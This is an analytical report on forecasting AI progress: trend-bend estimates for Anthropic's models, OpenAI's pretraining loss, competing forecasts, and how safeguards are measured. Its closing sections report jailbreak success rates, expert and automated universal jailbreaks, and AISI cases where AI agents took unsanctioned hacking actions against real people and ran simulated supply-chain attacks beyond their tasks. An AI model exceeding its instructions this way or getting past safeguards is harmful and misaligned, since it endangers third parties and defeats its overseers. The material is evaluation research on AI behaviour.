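The earlier slope hardly depends on the breakpoint, so almost all the disagreement is about the later slope. The only model on the line after Opus 4.6 is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. Over such a short period, the release date greatly affects the slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model one month later, the gain would have been spread over three months instead of two, and the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3. The lower ratio is safer to use, though it also depends heavily on Mythos Preview.

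Anthropic repeated the analysis with families of benchmarks and groups of models removed. The bend in the trend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic also repeated the analysis for each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This was a sensible precaution, because if every new model had appeared to bend the trend when it came out, another apparent bend would mean little.

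Anthropic said the greatest uncertainty came from the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could give Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so its score had large error bars. Anthropic concluded that its progress had accelerated in the period leading to Mythos Preview, but said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

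The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, gave some evidence. It compared Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with a line through Anthropic's earlier models that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above, which is within the normal error.

Opus 4.7, the ninth model, is only weak evidence of a return to the old trend, because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not raise Anthropic's record. Its result suggests that Anthropic's Opus models were improving at their usual pace, but evaluators who wanted to know whether the record was rising faster still had to wait for the next model to break it.

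### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues had studied the same kind of test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer. They generated models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then calculated the resulting scores. Their method used only these scores to estimate each model's capability. It then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models, and reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before it.

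With moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was not much quicker to detect than a twofold one.

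Quick detection came with false positives. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

Suppose an evaluator again starts with a 20% probability that progress has doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real acceleration. In 1,000 such situations, the method would detect all 200 real accelerations and raise about 304 false alarms, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

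They also applied the method to real models. It placed the change in slope in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they set for detecting an acceleration. By their conversion to time horizons, the doubling time would have fallen from about 6.4 months to 3.3. They point out that METR's data also suggest an acceleration in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

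The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a useful precedent for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Someone who extrapolated the trend in September 2024, just as these models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. All the later models that raised the record in the data were reasoning models. Evaluators had to see several of them before they could tell that the change would last.

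A line that can bend will fit past data at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust. To account for this, Epoch AI compares seven possible trend shapes: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and all others, a line that may bend once, and four curves that steepen continuously. It accepts the bend only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters.

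### What the internal models added

By autumn 2026, evaluators could estimate the trend from more models, including some unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

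Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The internal models matter because they came after Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a one-off rise at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that the internal models rule this out because they keep improving too fast. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

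A one-off rise and a faster trend can also happen together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and agreed that a rise alone does not fit, but found that a rise at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If that is right, part of METR's figure of 1.9 comes from a single step, and progress after that step is slower than the figure suggests.

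When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, the ratio for one company's models is a poor estimate of the ratio for the whole field.

The precise ratio matters because Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On speed alone, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval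 of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either view.

### Do observers update too much on one model?

Some people think observers change their view of AI progress too readily when one model scores well. This objection came up when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to about 21 hours. Other benchmarks showed a much smaller lead over earlier models, and one estimate based on them put the time horizon at about 200 minutes.

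A single measurement of this kind shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the slope very much, as the objection says. In the invented case, even a ninth model exactly on the faster line raised the probability only from 20% to 36%. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the next Opus model, Opus 4.6, was slightly above METR's trend at the 50% success rate, well within its interval, and looked exactly on trend at 80%. Anyone who revised the trend because of the 50% result alone left out the 80% result.

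Underestimating the rate of progress is just as possible. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible acceleration and chose 24 hours as her middle estimate, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR had already put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Her middle estimate would then be right only if the time horizon doubled just once in the remaining ten months, which is slower than any trend METR has published.

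Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she still thought her forecast was much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.5 also remained high on METR's new suite, but this is only weak confirmation because the two suites share so many tasks.

The absence of an expected jump is also a reason to revise the estimated rate of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

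AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and the next two models were above both trends. METR's published doubling times have also become shorter. If evaluators generally overreacted, they would often have to lengthen their estimates again after a period without large jumps. The revisions so far are weak evidence that the official estimates have reacted too slowly, since there have been few of them and they all describe the same stretch of rapid progress.

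An evaluator can also estimate a model's capability separately from the slope of the trend. In the invented case, once the evaluator has ruled out a fluke, the eighth model is about seven months ahead of the old trend, whether or not later models climb faster. The people responsible for protections against the model can act on that estimate immediately. Waiting to be sure about the slope is risky because the tenth model arrives six months after the eighth and, if the faster trend is real, has a time horizon nearly six times as long.

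## Explaining the jump and forecasting the next model

Evaluators usually forecast the next model by extending a trend line, which works only if the causes of past progress continue. Suppose the best time horizon doubled every six months until a jump, and then every three months until it reached 16 hours. If the speed-up came from a method that companies can use only once, the gains remain but the doubling time returns to six months, and the best horizon a year later is 64 hours. If the cause of the speed-up continues, the best horizon a year later is 256 hours.

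The trend line looks the same in both cases on the day of the forecast, so forecasters have to ask how the company improved the model. The main candidates are more computing power, better algorithms and data, more reinforcement learning, and AI systems doing some of the research.

### Computing power, algorithms and data

A company can get an unusually good model by spending much more than usual on one training run. It can't raise its spending that fast every time, so the next models should improve more slowly. Outsiders need to know how much computation each run used to recognise this cause, and companies rarely publish that.

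Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave a little of this information for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He thinks better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's progress came mainly from giant training runs, although Mythos Preview may be one of the models that took more than 10²⁶ operations.

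Kaplan also thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it for experiments, so a company with more chips may find better algorithms without training a larger model.

Ho and colleagues estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured efficiency gains directly in an experiment on small models. They trained the models on combinations of published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public datasets from the same years, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

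Much of the gap between 1.9 and 6 probably comes from the size of the models. Many innovations help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times as large. When a company scales up such a design, computing power and algorithms both cause the jump, and no calculation can cleanly separate their contributions.

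Data improvements could run out, because there is only so much companies can do to clean a fixed amount of web text, and Patel and Han did not test how well AI-written text can replace it. But they mention Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

### OpenAI's pretraining curve

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders rare data on one of these causes, covering several years. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

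The measure is the same loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Repeating this for each of N tokens gives probabilities p₁ to p_N, and the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. Turning it around, e^(−L) is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, to which the middle column adds the probabilities:

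| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had measured. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

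This was a surprise because scaling laws suggest a slowdown. In the formula OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss, each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the distance between the loss and its floor by the same proportion. If computing power grows steadily, the loss therefore falls a little less each year.

The two slopes give very different forecasts. Going from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's next window of 0.68–0.70 would take about five or six months at the new pace and roughly three years at the old one. But even with a perfect forecast of the loss, evaluators wouldn't know what to test for. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

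### Was the fall in loss a one-off?

The factor of seven is large partly because METR compares the new pace with an average that includes a long period of little improvement. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was that large. OpenAI's pretraining then hardly improved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

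A standstill followed by a steep fall also suggests a backlog of research. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, OpenAI could apply all that research and put its existing computing power into a few larger runs. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

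gw's backlog explanation seems right for the start of the steep fall. But a backlog should run out, and the internal model that METR left out had an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. If loss keeps falling at a similar rate over OpenAI's next two or three models, gw's explanation will become hard to defend.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models only on its own code and acknowledges that the set is small. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase doubts but can't rule out. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens for the same code and OpenAI made no correction, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. That would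 hide about two years of progress at the old rate and make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less marked than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so their loss values aren't directly comparable. Still, the curve bends more sharply for OpenAI, the company that had stalled, as gw's explanation would predict.

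### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. By the early rule of thumb, a 22-point gap on Epoch's index is more than four doublings of the time horizon. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability while barely changing the loss.

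The opposite also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching bend. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, Techkoll reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that skill can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining changes little. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from this skill at first and more from pretraining later, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. If the hypothesis is right, forecasters who relied on loss would have missed the progress of 2024 and 2025, and those who relied on the index would have missed the later change in what caused it.

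If reinforcement learning caused a jump, the gains should be largest on the kinds of task that companies train for. There is some evidence of this in Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated around 2024 on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But companies also began letting models reason at greater length during the same few months, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that reinforcement learning was the cause.

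A boost from reinforcement learning should also fade. Suppose a company uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and increases that amount tenfold every year. Reinforcement learning would match pretraining after two years, and after that it couldn't keep growing tenfold a year unless the whole computing budget did too. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made this argument about the models of 2025 and estimated that reinforcement learning's catch-up would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

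Different companies may get this boost at different times. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, and by about the same factor, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same boost from reinforcement learning, only later. A forecaster should then expect Anthropic to continue at its new pace for a while, but has no reason to expect that pace to double again.

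### AI doing AI research

Many observers instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping to build their successors. This cause matters most for forecasts because each better model could speed up work on the next.

AI does more of the research than it did. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. At Anthropic, contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's research *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

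Neither figure shows that the models improved faster as a result. More productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas, and writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more good ideas. The best evidence would be records of which improvements came from AI and how much each one contributed to a finished model.

Timing gives a little evidence about whether AI help with research caused the bend of early 2026. gw estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the OpenAI model behind the bend probably began training in late 2025. Any AI help with its design must have come from the weaker agents of that year. Such help is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the bend, but it is a more plausible contributor to models from the autumn of 2026 onwards. Pachocki expects a larger contribution, and wrote that the field could conceivably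 see an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models:

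h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the level at which the curve flattens, and the two δs set its steepness and position. The curve stops steepening at its inflection point, which they placed on 6 June 2025.

At the inflection point the expression inside σ is zero, so h is exactly γ/2, and the curve can never rise above twice its height on the inflection date. On METR's first suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August, so the ceiling is probably between three and five hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, at about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview at 16 or more. Those estimates are imprecise and come from the newer suite, but they are much too high for this curve.

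The S-curve had appeared to fit far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. A 20% error for a model with a two-hour horizon is 24 minutes, which counts far more than predicting ten minutes for GPT-4 when its horizon is five. Curves that match the last few models therefore score better on their measure. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, and they were more interested in showing that exponential forecasts are fragile than in making their own forecast.

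They also modeled the time horizon as the product of basic ability and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Growth can then look exponential as long as a new technique starts improving quickly whenever an old one flattens. In their model, basic ability had its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. OpenAI's loss curve partly supports this, because its pretraining was nearly flat in 2024 and 2025. But pretraining then started improving again, which a model made of two S-curves can't represent.

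After METR's January 2026 update, a writer on the forum LessWrong forecast a milder slowdown. The writer's best guess was that reinforcement learning would soon use a large share of the computing budget, and that the doubling time would return to about seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

METR's tasks are too easy for the latest models to test the predicted slowdown, so the next best check is Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.6, which is 8.6 points above GPT-5 from seven months earlier, a rate of about 15 points a year. By late October the best models scored 166 or slightly above, so the rate since March was about 12 or 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index has risen almost twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, so a return to the earlier pace would mean roughly eight points a year. The predicted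 slowdown had therefore not arrived by October, and the small drop in the rate is well within the index's margin of error. The forecast extends into 2027, so it could still turn out right.

### Forecasts of continued speed

The AI Futures Project, a research group, revised its estimates in the other direction. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's new suite, results for three new models including Opus 4.6, and their own further analysis. Both also moved up their median forecasts for when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

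Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for this milestone, from three years of work to one. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 10.7 more doublings. That is 59 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 43 months at 4. The lower requirement saves about six more months at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's actual median is earlier than this simple extrapolation gives because the group's model lets progress speed up as AI takes over research. His forecast is also sensitive to a single AI system, since Opus 4.6 affected both his doubling time and the time horizon he required.

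Mythos Preview provided little evidence about whether the revision was right. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, a doubling time of 4 months predicts a horizon of about 17 hours two months later, and a doubling time of 5.5 months predicts about 15 hours. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview isn't precise enough to distinguish between the two predictions.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons inferred from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months if the gap stayed constant. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew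 much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The gap in level is a serious problem for anyone who reads a benchmark horizon as a forecast of automated jobs. The growth rate is less clear. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplied the odds of success by 2.85. If the slope β in METR's curve is 0.6, that corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the time horizon, or one every four months. If β is 1.2, it corresponds to one every eight months. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with both the fast and the slow forecasts until someone measures how sharply success on its tasks falls as they get longer.

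### How well the forecasts did

The fairest way to compare forecasting methods is to make forecasts using only earlier data, then check them against the later results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from the release date or computing power, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score.

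METR's doubling times from January 2026 allow a similar test, because METR published them before it measured Mythos Preview. The table extends each one to 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model:

| Doubling time | Starting from GPT-5 (214 minutes, August 2025) | Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 8.4 hours | 8.6 hours |
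| 131 days (since 2023) | 12.9 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 23.7 hours | 15.1 hours |

Mythos Preview's measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The long-run trend gave the least accurate forecast, at the very bottom of that interval, and the trend since 2024 gave the most accurate. A forecaster relying on the most recent data would have expected roughly this result, even though the model was well above both of AISI's trends for hacking.

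In 2026 forecasters mostly admitted to having been too cautious. Cotra said this of her January forecast, AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for longer, and the AI Futures Project had expected programming agents to improve more slowly over three to five months than they did. But in the same update, the AI Futures Project also judged that it had overestimated the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, the scenario it had published a year earlier, because events were moving only about 65% as fast. The scenario assumed that progress would keep accelerating, while the cautious forecasts assumed that recent accelerations would partly fade. Actual progress up to early 2026 fell between the two.

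The next round of forecasts will be harder to score. If the horizon doubles every 89 days from 16 hours in April, it would reach about 107 hours by early December, but METR's current tasks can't distinguish a model with a 107-hour horizon from one with a 30-hour horizon.

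## Measuring how fast control measures improve

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index are flawed, but each puts models from different years on one scale. Control measures have no such scale. Evaluators judge a safeguard by how often it fails or how long an expert needs to break it, a model's conduct by how often it misbehaves in a test, and software repair by how many known flaws people have fixed. Nobody knows how many repaired flaws are worth an extra hour of an attacker's time, so evaluators have no sensible way to add these numbers up.

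An average would also be misleading because an attacker can pick the weakest point. Refusing every request for help with a weapon doesn't stop someone who has stolen the model and can remove the refusals. Outsiders have no score for protection against theft. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of tool use for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can't tell how much harder these changes make a theft.

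A safeguard can also get weaker while the model stays the same. A model that could solve a hacking exercise in April can still solve it in December, but a safeguard that worked in April may fail in December because someone has published a new way around it. The safeguard's score therefore depends on the attackers as well as on the model.

### How often a safeguard fails

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is probably the closest thing to a common test of misuse safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, tries jailbreaks on many models and measures the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. It has results for 54 models, including these three from November 2026:

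| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% |

The last column is a calculation from Gray Swan's figures, using the formula

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and n is the number of attempts. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

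Real attackers can try more than once, and a single-attempt success rate doesn't show how likely they are to succeed eventually. Suppose the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. At one extreme, every attack might have a 1.4% chance of working, and a patient attacker would eventually get through. At the other, 1.4% of attacks might work every time and the rest never, so repeating a bad attack would be useless, but anyone who copied a good one would succeed at once. The rate also doesn't account for the developer's response, which may include closing the attacker's account after dozens of suspicious requests.

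Ratios are more useful than differences for comparing failure rates. Cutting a rate from 20% to 10% doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards fail about a quarter as often as those of Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan dates one day later.

That is nearly as large as the improvement OpenAI reported between two of its own generations. In its hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests and GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, an improvement of 2.3 halvings. The tests differ, but the comparison suggests that a trend fitted to every company's models could easily reflect which company released a model last.

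OpenAI had reported a similar improvement, about 2.5 halvings, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That figure came from a different set of requests, so it can't be added to the later one. To compare several generations, evaluators would have to try the same attacks on all of them. They could then adapt the formula that Ho and colleagues use for capability:

P(attack succeeds) = σ(α(A − S))

Here A would be the strength of the attack, S the strength of the safeguard, and α how sharply success depends on the difference between them. But an attack doesn't have one fixed strength. It may work only on the model it was designed for, and developers can train their next model to resist attacks they have already seen. A scale built on old attacks would then make new models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt.

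Gray Swan collects adaptive attacks through public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are talking to. In the competition of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a safeguard. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 of the participants broke anything, averaging about 133 breaks each for a total of 157,308. If another thousand beginners had joined, the average break rate would probably have been lower even with the same safeguards. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models within a competition than for comparing one competition with the next.

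### How long an expert needs to break one

AISI measures the attacker's effort instead. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long.

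A fortyfold increase in six months is one doubling about every five weeks. But this rate comes from only two models, and the two tests measured rather different work. The expert broke the earlier model with a method that was already public, and spent the 10 minutes finding and applying it. Breaking the later model took 7 hours and required the expert to invent a new method. If someone had then published that method, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes.

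The improvement was also in one of the most heavily defended categories. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, breaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. That thirtyfold difference within one model is almost as large as the difference AISI found between two models. Someone who tested only biological requests would therefore see excellent progress even if defenses against fraud or hacking had barely improved.

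AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. The safeguards only delayed AISI's experts, but AISI expects a novice to need far longer, so the delay could still prevent many people from jailbreaking these systems.

More capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

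Safeguards are harder to forecast than capabilities. A developer that trains a better model can expect improvements in many skills it didn't specifically work on, but safeguards against a particular kind of misuse may not improve at all unless someone decides to improve them. Past trends in safeguards therefore largely reflect companies' priorities, which can change from one release to the next.

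AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't include any of the jumps of 2026. Its unit of measurement, hours of expert time, is also becoming less useful. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). Seven hours of work may be a serious obstacle if an expert has to do it, but probably isn't if an inexpensive program can, so evaluators need to report the cost of computing too.

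Expert hours are also of little use for measuring safeguards on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and kept their useful abilities, but that further training might undo it. To measure this safeguard, evaluators would have to estimate the effort needed to restore the missing ability, which is different from the effort needed for a jailbreak.

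### How often models misbehave

Misuse safeguards protect against people who want to do harm, but a model can also do harmful things that nobody asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two testing organisations had disclosed such cases, and by October AISI had tightened the security of its test environment.

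Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested for the same behaviour without putting real systems at risk. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI gave models a hacking exercise in which other language models simulated everything outside the model being tested, including the results of its actions. AISI prompted the models only to complete the exercise, and counted how often they took harmful actions outside the exercise, such as supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people rely on.

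In one category, the misbehavior rate was 2% for GPT-5.5, 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives another figure from the same tests. The rate depends on what AISI counts, but Astra misbehaved more often than either older model.

The rate in that category rose by a factor of about 4.4 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and by about the same factor from Sol to Astra. Extrapolating this trend would be a mistake because another such increase would give a rate of 171%. A percentage has to level off eventually, even if the behaviour it measures keeps getting worse.

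These rates don't measure capability. When AISI tested whether models could break into Zero Energy, it assigned the attack as the task and counted successes. In the simulations, it counted harmful actions that weren't part of the task, and another language model decided whether they worked. A model that was excellent at hacking but always stayed within its instructions would score 0%, while a poor one that kept trying forbidden attacks could score close to 100%. A developer could also lower the rate by training a model to misbehave less, without removing any of its hacking skill.

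Capability can still affect the rate. A weak model may give up before it thinks of creating a false identity, so better planning and persistence may explain some of the rise from 2% to 38.8%. But a stronger model can also complete more exercises honestly. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions, and a task that is nearly impossible for GPT-5.5 may be manageable for Astra. Evaluators can't separate these effects using only the three rates. It would help to run each model on exercises of several difficulties and compare the models on tasks that each finds about equally hard.

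AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber safeguards off as well, so the 38.8% doesn't show how often customers would see a completed attack. To estimate that, an evaluator would also need to know how often people give the model this kind of task and how many forbidden actions the safeguards miss.

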